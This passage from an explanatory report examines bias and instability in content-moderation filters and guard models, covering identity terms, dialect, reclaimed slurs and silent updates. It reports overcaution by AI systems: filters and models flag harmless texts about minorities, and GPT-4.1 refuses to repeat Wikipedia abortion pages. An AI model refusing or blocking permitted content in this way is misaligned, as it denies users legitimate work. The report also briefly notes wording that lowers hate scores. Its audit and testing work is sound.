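OpenAI's endpoint had the largest ratio, 5.05, but it wrongly flagged a smaller share of the acceptable texts about men than Claude did. It wrongly flagged only about 3% of the AI-related texts, so its ratio means it flagged roughly 15% of the acceptable ones about men. Claude flagged about 25% of those because it flagged more texts overall.

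The results for men probably reflect plots more than the word "men". When the researchers read 50 wrongly flagged AI-related texts from each service, violence was the most common theme for most services, and many of the texts summarised shootings or action scenes. Films that Wikipedia's editors classify as about men may contain more fighting. Proebsting and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the group's effect from that of the rest of the story.

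Their results for religion are harder to explain this way. After allowing for the length and type of text, non-Christian religion was the only one of the nine labels associated with worse errors on every service. But Google's result is hard to interpret, because its service also scores topics such as health and religion, and the researchers used each text's highest score in any category. An innocent story about a mosque could therefore score high just because the service correctly recognised its subject.

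Filters were also more likely to flag texts about disability as self-harm, texts about sexual orientation as sexual, and texts about non-Christian religions as hateful. A deployer that turned off a hate filter to unblock texts about wheelchair users might therefore see no improvement, because the self-harm filter could be blocking them.

The researchers' results on Dixon's template sentences help isolate the effect of the group's name. OpenAI had trained its endpoint on similar sentences, which seems to have worked for most groups, since the endpoint flagged almost none of the harmless sentences about race, gender, religion or disability. But its ratio was 3.59 for LGBT terms and 1.83 for straight ones. For non-Christian religions, the ratio was 0.1 on the templates but 2.19 in the larger collection of short texts, so training on simple sentences can remove a bias from a simple test without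 removing it from ordinary writing.

### Twitch's strictest setting

Broadcasters on Twitch, a live video site, are in much the same position as deployers. Twitch supplies a chat filter called AutoMod, and each broadcaster chooses which categories to filter and how strictly. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, tested AutoMod in December 2024 and January 2025. They set up private broadcasts and used automated accounts to send messages from four collections of hateful and harmless texts.

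At its strictest setting, AutoMod flagged only 22% of the hateful messages but also 16% of the harmless ones. Broadcasters could do little about this by adjusting the strictness, because once the filter was on, stricter settings improved its overall performance by only 1.1%.

The researchers then tested whether AutoMod could recognise harmless uses of sensitive words. They picked 20 sensitive words and phrases that were not slurs, and had GPT-4o write educational or supportive messages containing them. AutoMod flagged 98.5% of these messages at the strictest setting and 89.5% at a lower one. Twitch's own guidelines allow people to use otherwise prohibited words "in an empowering way" when their intent is clear. The test was small and used artificial messages, but the error rate is so high that more natural messages would probably still have shown a serious problem.

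Slurs had an even stronger effect. Shukla and colleagues took 110 hateful messages without slurs that AutoMod had missed, and replaced each group's ordinary name with a slur. AutoMod blocked all of them. The messages were already hateful, so the filter was evidently relying on the vocabulary. It also ignored the rest of the conversation, blocking the same 35 of 100 hateful messages whether or not the researchers mixed in 100 harmless ones.

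Some messages disappeared before AutoMod checked them, and most of these contained particular slurs. The researchers suspect that a separate site-wide filter removed them. If so, a broadcaster who turned AutoMod down to allow discussion of a slur might still find viewers' messages blocked.

### Missing hate that uses no obvious words

A filter that relies on identity terms and slurs will block some harmless texts that contain them and miss hateful texts that don't. One statement in ToxiGen, that people's worth depends on how much melanin is in their skin, is plainly racist but names no group and contains no insult. On ToxiGen, Perspective flagged only 1.2% of the acceptable texts but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. In the Twitch test, AutoMod caught 7% of the hateful ToxiGen texts.

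Hartmann and colleagues found the same weakness in posts written by people. In a collection that focused on stereotypes and indirect insults, Perspective missed 55% of the hateful posts and OpenAI's endpoint missed 53.4%. Amazon's service missed 25.1%. Google's missed 22.4%, but it also flagged half of the acceptable posts.

Hartmann and colleagues found that pleasant words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" lowered the scores the services gave hateful texts, which could help to hide an attack. The services also performed poorly when writers used an unfamiliar or altered name for a group, as someone might do to avoid a filter.

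The same group can suffer from both kinds of error. LGBTQ+ people were the most consistently disadvantaged in the swap test, and the services also tended to miss indirect attacks on them. Changing the threshold can't solve both problems, because reducing one kind of error increases the other.

The services often missed hate aimed at Asian and Latino people, whose group names tended to score lower in the swap test. A provider that measured only false positives might conclude that it was treating these groups well.

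### Disputed labels, artificial sentences and old versions

These error rates depend on other people's decisions about what counts as hateful. When two of the researchers on the 2025 audit reread a sample of supposed false positives, they judged 13% of Perspective's and 10% of OpenAI's to be hateful. They also thought that between 7% and 12% of each service's supposed misses weren't hateful, and they were often unsure.

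Hartmann and colleagues tried to limit the problem by using only texts on which at least three annotators had agreed. This removes many doubtful labels, but also difficult cases that a real filter would have to decide. The swap test is a better answer because it doesn't depend on the labels. If "gay" raises the score of an otherwise identical neutral sentence, that result holds however hate speech is defined.

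A weakness of the swap test is that its sentences are often artificial. Few people would type "Being Muslim is fun" into a bank's chatbot. Dixon's team recognised this early on. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, by Borkan, Dixon and others (2019), introduced a large collection of real comments labelled for the groups they mention. Proebsting and colleagues used 445,293 comments from it. Hartmann and colleagues also ran their swap test on real posts and found that most minority terms still scored higher, though the results varied more.

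The case for identity-term bias is strong because researchers found it in both artificial sentences and real comments. Artificial sentences show that the group's name changes the score. Real comments are needed to show how often mistakes occur in practice, but they don't show whether the name caused them.

The current size of the bias is harder to determine. Hartmann and colleagues ran their first two experiments twice in 2024, a few months apart, and got consistent results, so a temporary fault is unlikely to explain them. But OpenAI released a new moderation model that September, after the tests had ended, and Jigsaw is closing Perspective. The researchers call their results a snapshot and published their method so that others could repeat it. That is difficult when providers don't identify their versions, because an auditor may not know whether a different result reflects a new model.

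*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that anyone can download on sentences from the web: Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and a research model called MD-Judge. The study also tested four filters that developers use to clean training data, including Shutterstock's word list. It compared how often each system flagged sentences that mentioned transgender people and sentences that used terms for cisgender people (those who aren't transgender).

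| System | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |
| Shutterstock's word list | 48.5% | 76.8% |

The percentages are high partly because the researchers compared only sentences that at least one of the four training-data filters had flagged. The percentages therefore don't show what share of all mentions these systems would block. The gap between the columns is more informative, but the researchers used real sentences rather than pairs that were identical except for the group named, so the topics may also have differed.

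Llama Guard 3 flagged 95.9% of the sentences mentioning Central Americans, compared with 26.2% for other regions. Stranisci and colleagues interpret this as bias against a marginalised group, but the region's name may have had little to do with it. Of the same sentences, 99.3% contained a word from Shutterstock's list, which consists mainly of sexual terms, so many may have come from sexual websites.

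Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove them. They would have kept 91.3% of the sentences that the three models flagged. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so this figure overstates how often the models are wrong. The students disagreed with each other on 15% of the sentences.

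## Dialect and reclaimed slurs

A message can also score badly without naming any group, because of its dialect. The blocklist used to filter C4 removed a much larger share of pages in African American English than in other kinds of English, and classifiers that score whole sentences make a similar mistake. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives two examples from Perspective. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6% for toxicity, while "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same thing in African American English, scored 95%. "What's up, bro!" scored 7%, but a version with a friendly form of the n-word scored 90%.

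African American English is a dialect common among African Americans, though not all of them use it and some other people do. It has its own grammar, in which "She at the library studying" is a complete sentence. In the first example, "his ass" means "him". An annotator who doesn't know the dialect may label the phrase as rude, and a classifier trained on those labels will learn to do the same.

### How the dialect became a sign of offence

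Sap and colleagues needed to identify African American English in collections of tweets that didn't record who had written them. They used a program that estimates, from a tweet's words, how likely it is to be in African American English. Other researchers had trained the program on about 60 million tweets with known locations, using census figures on race in those places to work out which words were typical of which population.

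The researchers ran this program on two collections of tweets widely used to train hate speech classifiers. In the first, paid online workers had labelled about 25,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive or neither. The more a tweet resembled African American English, the more likely it was to be labelled "offensive", with a correlation of 0.42. In the second, which had about 100,000 tweets, the correlation with the label "abusive" was about 0.35.

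These correlations don't prove that the labels were wrong, because the first collection was gathered by searching for terms from a database of hate speech and may have picked up different kinds of tweets from different groups. But a classifier trained on the labels would learn the correlations whatever their cause. Sap and colleagues trained one classifier on each collection and tested it on tweets not used in its training. The table shows how often each classifier gave a tweet a label that the annotators had not given it.

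| Wrongly applied label | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| "Offensive" (first collection) | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| "Abusive" (second collection) | 26.0% | 4.5% |

An overall accuracy figure would have hidden the first gap. That classifier correctly labelled 94.3% of the tweets in African American English and 87.5% of those in white-aligned English, probably because most of the first group had the label "offensive", which the classifier readily gave them. A provider that published only accuracy by dialect could therefore appear to favour the speakers whose harmless tweets it blocked most often.

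The dialect program sorts tweets by their wording, not by who wrote them, so the researchers also tested the classifiers on 5.4 million tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey. Tweets by African Americans were about 1.5 times as likely as those by white people to be labelled "offensive". The researchers acknowledge that this comparison assumes neither group's tweets are ruder on average.

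They also checked whether a single word was responsible by recalculating the correlations without the tweets that contained it. Almost all the correlations remained. The exception was the label "hateful" in the second collection, where the correlation with the dialect fell from 0.14 to 0.05 without the tweets containing the form of the n-word that ends in "-a". That one reclaimed slur accounted for most of the label's correlation with the dialect.

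### What happened when annotators knew the dialect

If annotators were misreading the dialect, information about it should change their labels. Sap and colleagues tested this with 1,351 tweets and three separate groups of online workers. One group saw only the tweet, the second saw the tweet and the program's estimate of its dialect, and the third saw the tweet and an estimate of the author's race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

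| What the workers saw | Could it offend anyone? | Does it offend you? |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Tweet and likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Tweet and author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the differences from the first row are statistically significant except the one between 26.9% and 23.2%. Workers found the same words less offensive once they had some idea of who was speaking.

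The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of that information, however. The instructions for the second and third groups also told workers that certain words, including the "-a" form of the n-word, are harmless when Black people use them. Some workers may have been following this advice, and others may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. About three-quarters of the workers were white, so the results also don't show how African American annotators would have labelled the tweets. A provider may not need to know whether the dialect label or the advice affected their judgements, since it could give its annotators both.

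### Later tests of dialect

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber reached a similar result in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019). They trained classifiers on five collections of tweets, including the two that Sap's team used. They compared the classifiers' labels for tweets by people who mostly wrote in African American English and people who mostly wrote in white-aligned English. In nine of eleven comparisons, the first group's tweets got the negative label more often. One classifier labeled 17% of them offensive, compared with 6.5% of the second group's.

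Some of this gap could reflect differences in how often each group used swear words and slurs. Davidson and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only tweets with the n-word, and then only tweets with the b-word, an insult for women. The gaps usually shrank but didn't disappear. Both teams used the same program to identify the dialect, so their findings aren't fully independent.

More recent tests find the problem in other systems. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran 10,000 tweets in each dialect through toxic-bert, a free toxicity classifier that many developers use. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for African American English and 0.15 for standard American English. At every threshold between the two extremes, the classifier flagged more of the tweets in African American English, so a deployer couldn't have removed the gap by changing the threshold. But Ghimire assumed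 that all 20,000 tweets were harmless, and the classifier's developers now recommend a newer model.

*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) avoids that assumption. It tested software that detects emotions, and for tweets rich in African American English it used labels only from African Americans fluent in the dialect. Among tweets that weren't angry, one popular model, SpanEmo, detected anger in 25% of those in general American English and 60% of those in African American English. Emotion detection is a different task from moderation, but a filter that classifies ordinary speech as angry could easily classify it as abusive too.

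The best evidence here on current guard models, which are language models trained to act as filters, concerns languages and scripts rather than dialects of English. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five freely available systems in eleven languages, using harmless sentences that resembled hate speech and hateful sentences without slurs or swearing. The Hindi sentences were in Latin letters, as people often write the language online.

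| System | Harmless English flagged | Harmless Hindi flagged | Hateful English missed | Hateful Hindi missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, small version | 41.3% | 22.7% | 15.0% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, larger version | 26.2% | 19.9% | 8.6% | 77.1% |

Both versions flagged fewer sentences in Hindi than in English, whether or not the sentences should have been flagged. Their lower false positive rate in Hindi therefore doesn't show that they treated Hindi speakers better. In Hindi, the larger version was close to chance at telling the two kinds of sentence apart. Moving to the larger model helped English speakers considerably but Hindi speakers almost not at all.

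Another system, PolyGuard, flagged 69% of the harmless sentences in Arabic, the highest rate for any language, and missed 15.9% of the hateful ones, compared with 0.7% in English. These systems are mainly meant to check requests to AI models, so hate speech tests may make them look worse than they are. Sabadin and colleagues work for or advise a company that sells a rival approach, though they tested none of its products and published their code.

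### Three hundred posts with reclaimed slurs

A reclaimed slur, such as "queer", is one that members of the group it once insulted use without hostile meaning. In HateCheck, a 2021 set of test sentences that Sabadin and colleagues reused, "We fought hard for queer rights" is harmless, while "That's only natural for a queer like you" is hateful. The four systems in the original HateCheck study, two of them commercial, classified only 18% to 40% of the reclaimed uses as harmless. They classified harmless swearing almost perfectly, probably because their training data contained plenty of it. In 2026, the small version of Qwen3Guard still flagged 52% of the reclaimed slurs, and Hartmann and colleagues found the same tendency in commercial services.

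Each HateCheck sentence has one correct answer. Real posts are harder to label, as Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) found when they asked members of the affected communities to label posts for *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, short for "if you know, you know". Their IYKYK corpus has 300 posts from Twitter and existing research collections, 100 each for the n-word, the b-word and the f-word, a slur for gay men. The 21 annotators were Black, LGBTQ+ or women, depending on the slur they worked on, and at least six labelled each set.

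The annotators judged whether the slur was reclaimed, assuming the post's author belonged to the community, and whether it was derogatory. They also said whether they would want a filter to report the post as hate speech, first if the author was a member and then if not.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance would produce, and 0.8 counts as high. They also compared the annotators with Perspective's score for attacks on identity:

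gap = average of |share of annotators who would report the post − Perspective's score|

| Slur | Agreement on whether it was reclaimed | Agreement on whether it was derogatory | Gap if the author is a member | Gap if the author is an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-word | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| b-word | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| n-word | −0.03 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.14 |

The annotators barely agreed on what counted as reclaimed, partly because some lacked relevant background. Two people disagreed about a tweet mentioning a "lemonade moment" because one recognised a reference to Beyoncé and the other thought the tweet was nonsense. Some posts used the f-word for cigarettes, as British people do. Other disagreements were about the word itself. A trans participant said the f-word belonged more to gay men and did not feel entitled to reclaim it.

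The last two columns are more useful for judging a filter. Perspective, which had no information about the authors, gave posts with the n-word scores close to what the annotators wanted if the author was an outsider, and far from what they wanted if the author was Black. None of these 100 posts scored below 0.40.

Chance and colleagues recruited annotators through groups for Black, queer and female AI researchers, and they don't present these volunteers as typical of their communities. A wider sample might have shown more or less agreement, but even this fairly similar group didn't agree on a single set of correct answers.

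### Eight models and Perspective on the same posts

*Policy Over Purpose*, by Christina Chance and Kai-Wei Chang, used the 300 posts to test possible replacements for Perspective. It covered four moderation systems (OpenAI's moderation model, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard), four general language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat) and Perspective itself. The study compared each system's answers with the annotators' majority vote, which it treated as correct.

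It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two people guessing at random will sometimes agree:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the annotators call 60 of 100 posts reclaimed and a model calls 50 of the 100 reclaimed, they would agree on about 50 posts by chance (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5). If they agree on 60, kappa is (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2. A negative kappa means they agree less often than they would by chance.

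The systems' kappas ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs. They were highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word, where the best system, Llama 3, reached only 0.04 and nearly all the others scored below zero. Around 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so always answering "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model were more accurate than that, and only after the researchers gave them definitions. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

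The result for the n-word is weaker evidence against the models than it seems. The annotators agreed on whether the word was reclaimed slightly less often than chance would predict, so their majority vote was a poor standard for scoring the models, and even an excellent model might have matched it badly. The annotators also assumed that the author belonged to the community, while the basic instructions to the models didn't mention this, so the models were to some extent answering a different question. WildGuard's result doesn't depend on the majority vote in the same way, because a filter that flags every reclaimed use is wrong about those uses however the disputed cases are decided.

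The researchers also had to convert some systems' outputs into "reclaimed" or "derogatory". They counted a post as derogatory if Llama Guard flagged it for any reason, even though it might flag a friendly post for sexual content. WildGuard's developers built it to judge requests to a chatbot, not social media posts. The study analyses written explanations from OpenAI's moderation model, but OpenAI's guide describes only flags and scores, so the figures for that system are hard to interpret. Most of the models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

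### Why adding a definition helped less than it seemed to

Some of these systems accept written instructions, so a deployer could try explaining what a reclaimed slur is. The researchers did this with ShieldGemma by adding a sentence to its hate speech policy saying that reclaimed language isn't a violation. They measured the effect with F1, which combines precision (*P*, the share of posts the system calls reclaimed that really are) and recall (*R*, the share of reclaimed posts it finds):

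F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest improvement in the study. But its scores fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. With a threshold of 0.5, a friendly post that went from 0.58 to 0.45 would now pass, and so would an insult that went from 0.54 to 0.48. *Policy Over Purpose* concludes that the system had become more lenient without getting better at distinguishing the two uses. That is slightly too strong, since the scores of reclaimed uses fell about twice as far, but much of the gain could have come from leniency alone. A program that labelled every post as reclaimed would have had a precision of 0.59, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.74, which is higher than ShieldGemma's.

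Definitions also raised F1 for GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and OpenAI's model but lowered it for Llama 3 and WildChat. The models that could explain their answers began repeating the definitions' wording, whichever answer they gave. A deployer reading those explanations might think the model had applied the new policy carefully when it had mostly copied the policy's wording.

### The same words from different speakers

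Better definitions can't help a filter tell friendly from abusive uses of a slur when the text is identical. Suppose a chat service receives 1,000 identical greetings containing the n-word, 800 between friends in the Black community and 200 from outsiders taunting strangers. A filter that receives only the text has to treat them all alike, so it either blocks the 800 friendly greetings along with the taunts or lets the 200 taunts through.

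In general, if a share *r* of the uses are friendly, blocking them all does less harm than allowing them all only if one missed insult is worse than *r* / (1 − *r*) wrongful blocks, which is 4 in this example. Someone who thinks a racist insult does ten times as much harm as a blocked greeting should block them all, and someone who thinks it does twice as much should allow them. Accuracy tests can't show which of them is right. The choice is especially awkward because the missed insults and the wrongful blocks harm the same community.

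Most real messages contain more clues than this. The writer may be talking about himself or telling a friend he loves her. One of Chance and colleagues' interviewees said that the n-word ending in "-er" signals malice more strongly than the form ending in "-a". The annotators also agreed more on whether a post was derogatory than on whether it was reclaimed, so a filter that focused on hostility would have the easier task. The dilemma remains for short or ambiguous messages, which are common in chat.

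People also find such cases difficult, even with far more time and information than a filter has. *Using LLMs to Moderate Content* (Boicel, 2024) describes an Instagram post that showed Arabic slurs for gay and effeminate men. Instagram's owner, Meta, removed the post, but the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions, reversed the removal. The person who posted it identified as Arab and had not meant to stir up hatred, but the argument over the post lasted about a year. Boicel doubts that LGBTQ+ Arabs themselves would agree on when the words are acceptable.

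One interviewee in the IYKYK study worried that removing a post to protect one reader could harm the people using the word for their own reasons, and concluded, "I don't know what a better world would be like." A provider has to choose between these two harms when it sets a threshold for a message like the greeting, and its choice applies to every deployer that keeps the default.

### What the proposed remedies would cost

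The most direct remedy is to give the filter information about the speaker's identity. A bank's chatbot could ask users for their race or sexuality and pass the answer to the filter's provider, but few people would want to give a bank that information to avoid a blocked message. Users could also lie to get an insult past the filter. Guessing identity from a person's profile or dialect would avoid asking, but Chance and colleagues reject this because it would help build surveillance systems. Guessing from dialect would also fail for Black users who write in standard English.

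A deployer that passes on a user's race in the hope of more lenient treatment might get more refusals instead. For *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) collected more than 24,000 responses from two freely available language models to prompts about gender, race, religion and politics. The models refused more often when the user introduced himself as Black, but hardly ever refused when the request instead contained features of African American English or Singapore English. These refusals came from the models themselves, not from a separate filter, and the researchers wrote the dialect phrases with an AI model's help.

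The filter could use the earlier conversation instead. Two people who have been joking for an hour are probably friends, whatever their race. This avoids guessing anyone's identity, but the provider would have to process much more private speech, a drawback Sabadin and colleagues acknowledge in their own preferred approach. Informing annotators about dialect, as Sap and colleagues did, is less intrusive because the provider would use the information only in training, and the finished filter would still receive only the message. However, an outsider imitating the dialect would benefit from the same leniency.

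Community annotators could correct mistakes that come from not knowing a dialect or a song lyric, but they can't be expected to agree where their community is divided. A majority vote hides the disagreement, and the outvoted annotators may be the people the word hurts most. A provider could record the split and treat the post as uncertain, but would still need a rule for uncertain posts. The work is also unpleasant and hard to staff. Of the 54 people who completed the first survey for the IYKYK study, 21 finished the labelling, for which they received a $45 gift card.

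Letting deployers adjust the filter would move the choice closer to the people it affects. Moderators of a forum for gay men know that most uses of the f-slur among its members are friendly, while a provider serving thousands of businesses can only work with average usage across them. With ShieldGemma, the moderators can write their own policy, though the small gain from adding a definition suggests they shouldn't expect precise results. WildGuard's output gives them no comparable way to adjust how it treats reclaimed slurs.

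Settings also have drawbacks. The same post might pass on one site and not on another, and its author couldn't easily predict which. If the deployer leaves the choice to individual users, those users have to decide how much abuse to risk seeing. Chance and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a participant objected to an on-off switch for filtering the n-word, because it would be especially awkward for African Americans who use the word among themselves. They would have to choose between hiding their friends' messages and seeing messages from racists.

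## Filters that change without notice, and who answers for the result

A forum for gay men may spend weeks finding settings that let its members use a reclaimed slur but still catch abuse. Those settings may stop working when the provider changes the filter. AWS updates its profanity list continually, and OpenAI warns that upgrades to its moderation endpoint may make customers' thresholds unsuitable. Neither promises to announce every change. An unannounced change to a list, model or threshold is called a silent update.

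### What can change and what a deployer notices

After a silent update, a deployer may notice only that the filter blocks more or fewer texts than before. The table gives invented examples of several kinds of change that can cause this.

| What changes | Example | What the deployer can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Words on a list | The provider adds "virgin" to its profanity list | New blocks, all on texts with the same word (Bedrock returns the word, Azure doesn't) |
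| Matching rule | The software starts deleting spaces | New blocks on phrases such as "as suspected" |
| Model | The provider retrains its classifier on newer comments | Scores rise for some texts and fall for others |
| Threshold | The cut-off behind the "high" setting falls from 0.4 to 0.3 | More blocks, but the same scores, if the provider returns any |
| Meaning of a category | "Harassment" now covers insults to politicians | New blocks on one subject, under the same category name |

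A deployer that gets only a yes or no from the filter can still rule out some causes of a change. Adding words to a list or lowering a threshold can only make the filter block more texts. If the filter also lets through texts that it used to block, the provider has probably retrained the model or made several changes at once.

Counting blocks is a poor way to detect changes in a filter. A local news site will block more comments in the week after a stabbing, even if its filter hasn't changed, because more readers are writing about violence. The count can also hide a change. If the filter stops blocking 40 kinds of harmless comment and starts blocking 40 others, the daily total may stay the same. To separate changes in the filter from changes in what people write, someone has to send the filter the same texts at two different times and compare its decisions.

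### The same sentences, two and a half years later

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, did this with Perspective. They used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences from the web for testing whether language models produce abusive text. Its creators had chosen the sentences by their Perspective scores, taking 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, and then split each sentence into an opening, called the prompt, and a continuation.

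The published scores date from before September 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues scored the same prompts again in February 2023, the number above 0.5, the usual cut-off for "toxic" in this research, had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. They describe this as a 49% decrease, but their counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts had gone from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 had gone the other way. A website using the same cut-off would have gone from blocking 22% of these prompts to 12%, without changing its settings.

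The effect also depended on the threshold. Among the full sentences, the number scoring at least 0.5 fell by half, from 50,000 to about 25,000. The number scoring at least 0.75 fell by almost four-fifths, from 25,000 to 5,228. A website that removed only the highest-scoring comments would therefore have seen the largest proportional drop in removals.

Many of the changes were clear improvements. The table shows some of the prompts whose scores changed most.

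| Prompt | Published score | Score in February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| "Are you developing an IoT product" | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| "The reason we're such consummate bullshitters is" | 0.10 | 0.78 |

"Semen" is Indonesian for "cement", and "IoT" stands for "internet of things". The older version seems to have overrated the toxicity of foreign names and technical terms while missing some obvious swearing. Many of the prompts no longer rated toxic contained the words "black", "white" or "sex", so Jigsaw may also have reduced the bias against identity terms that Dixon and colleagues had found. Comparing only the totals might suggest that Perspective had simply become more lenient.

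By the researchers' measure of how far a whole set of scores had moved, Perspective's threat scores shifted about twice as much as its toxicity scores, and its flirtation scores about half as much. A deployer that uses several scores would need to check a separate threshold for each.

### Rankings that moved

The updates also affected published comparisons of AI models. HELM, a benchmark run at Stanford University, gave each model a set of prompts and used Perspective to measure what share of its answers were toxic. It scored a model's answers when the model was added to the benchmark and then kept the result. Models added in different months could therefore have scores from different versions of Perspective.

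In April 2023, when HELM had been running for only about six months, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored answers of all 37 of its models. The share of toxic answers changed for only 13 models, but 24 changed rank, because rank also depends on other models' scores. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 stayed at 10.1% but dropped three places, while its text-curie-001 went from 10.7% to 9.0% and rose from 35th to 23rd. The models' scores were close together, so a small change in the filter could change a model's rank by many places.

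The same problem can make a new method look better than it is. UDDIA, a technique for making language models less abusive, had a published score of 33.2% on a measure based on the most toxic of 25 answers to each prompt. A few months later, the same answers scored 23.6%. The UDDIA paper had compared the technique with older ones, whose scores it took from an earlier paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the techniques together, UDDIA did worse relative to the others than in the published comparison.

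They found no announcement that explained such a large change. Jigsaw had an email group for news about Perspective but had told users there that it couldn't announce every update and that scores might change without warning. Businesses can be misled in the same way as researchers. If a forum introduces stricter rules in March and its provider retrains the filter in April, the forum's managers may credit the rules for a fall in comments labelled "toxic" when the retraining caused it.

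### Testing a filter with 2,000 fixed texts

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that maintainers of benchmarks such as HELM keep a control set, a fixed collection of texts to send to the filter repeatedly to detect changes. If the results change, the maintainers should rescore all the benchmark's models. A deployer can use the same method on a filter it has bought.

Suppose a deployer collects 2,000 texts typical of its service and sends them to the filter every week with the same settings. Last week the filter blocked 40 of them, and this week it blocked 58.

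| | Blocked this week | Passed this week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked last week | 38 | 2 | 40 |
| Passed last week | 20 | 1,940 | 1,960 |
| Total | 58 | 1,942 | 2,000 |

If a filter always gives the same text the same result, one changed result proves that something has changed. But some filters, particularly those built on language models, vary from one request to the next, so the deployer has to use statistics to work out whether random variation could explain the difference.

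Only the 22 texts with different results help to answer this. If the filter hadn't changed, each of these texts would be as likely to go from "passed" to "blocked" as the other way. The split between 20 and 2 would then be like tossing a coin 22 times and getting 20 heads. The probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is:

*p* = 2 × (1 + 22 + 231) / 2²² ≈ 0.0001

The numbers in brackets are how many ways there are to get zero, one or two texts in the smaller group. The result is about 1 in 8,000, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. This is McNemar's test, which is called a paired test because it compares two results for each text.

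Reusing the same texts makes the test much more sensitive. If the deployer had sent 2,000 different messages each week and seen 40 blocks and then 58, a gap that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. That evidence would be too weak to justify a complaint to the provider.

If random variation didn't cause the filter to release the two texts, the provider must have done more than lower the threshold or add words. Someone has to read the 22 texts to learn more. If 15 of the 20 new blocks mention Ramadan, the deployer has a specific problem to report, whereas the probability shows only that something changed. Reading the texts can also show whether the filter improved, since the 20 it newly blocked might be abuse that the old version missed.

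The test can miss small changes. If an update affects one in every 1,000 of the deployer's messages, there is a 14% chance that none of the 2,000 control texts is affected, and the most likely numbers are one or two. If the filter's results vary randomly, at least six texts would have to change in the same direction, and none in the other, to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* below 0.05). A deployer that ran the test weekly and acted on every result below that threshold would also get about two false alarms a year, so a stricter cut-off such as 0.001 makes more sense.

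A control set also goes out of date. Texts collected in 2024 won't contain slang from 2026, so the deployer can't use them to find out that the provider has started blocking it. The deployer can add new texts each year while keeping the old ones for comparison. It can also send the set twice on the same day to see how much the results vary when the filter probably hasn't changed. On services that promise stability, such as Google's adjustable filters for released Gemini models, the deployer can use the same test to check whether the provider is keeping its promise.

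### AI Watchman and the models' refusals

The public monitoring project AI Watchman applies this idea to political and social subjects. In 2025, its researchers collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics and saved a fixed version of each. They sent the pages to OpenAI's moderation endpoint every week. About every two weeks, they also asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to repeat the text of each page, and recorded when the models refused.

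The endpoint is a filter, while most refusals come from the models themselves. It flagged 2.4% of the pages, usually for violence. One flagged page, about Joe Biden's family, described the car crash that killed his first wife and daughter. The endpoint's results stayed constant between announced updates, so the researchers found no sign of a silent update. This is good news for deployers, although the monitoring covered only a few months.

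The models were less stable. Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's image in the world rose from 20% to 60%, during continued fighting in Gaza and news of ceasefire talks. GPT-5 and the endpoint showed no such increase. In the week of September 2, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages on abortion rose from zero to 20%. That week, Texas legislators debated a bill to restrict abortion medication and passed it on September 3. The next week, GPT-4.1's rate for abortion pages rose to 30%.

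These percentages come from few pages, since the project had at most about ten per topic on average. GPT-5's rise to 20% came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". In the paired test, two changes in the same direction would happen by chance half the time.

The researchers therefore repeated some requests 100 times each to see whether GPT-4.1's refusals were random. The model openly refused to repeat the "Abortion" page 88 times and evaded the request the other 12 times. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers. If it had already been refusing the "Abortion" page this often, the chance of seeing no open refusal in an earlier round would have been only 12%. The evidence for a real change is therefore much stronger for GPT-4.1 than for GPT-5.

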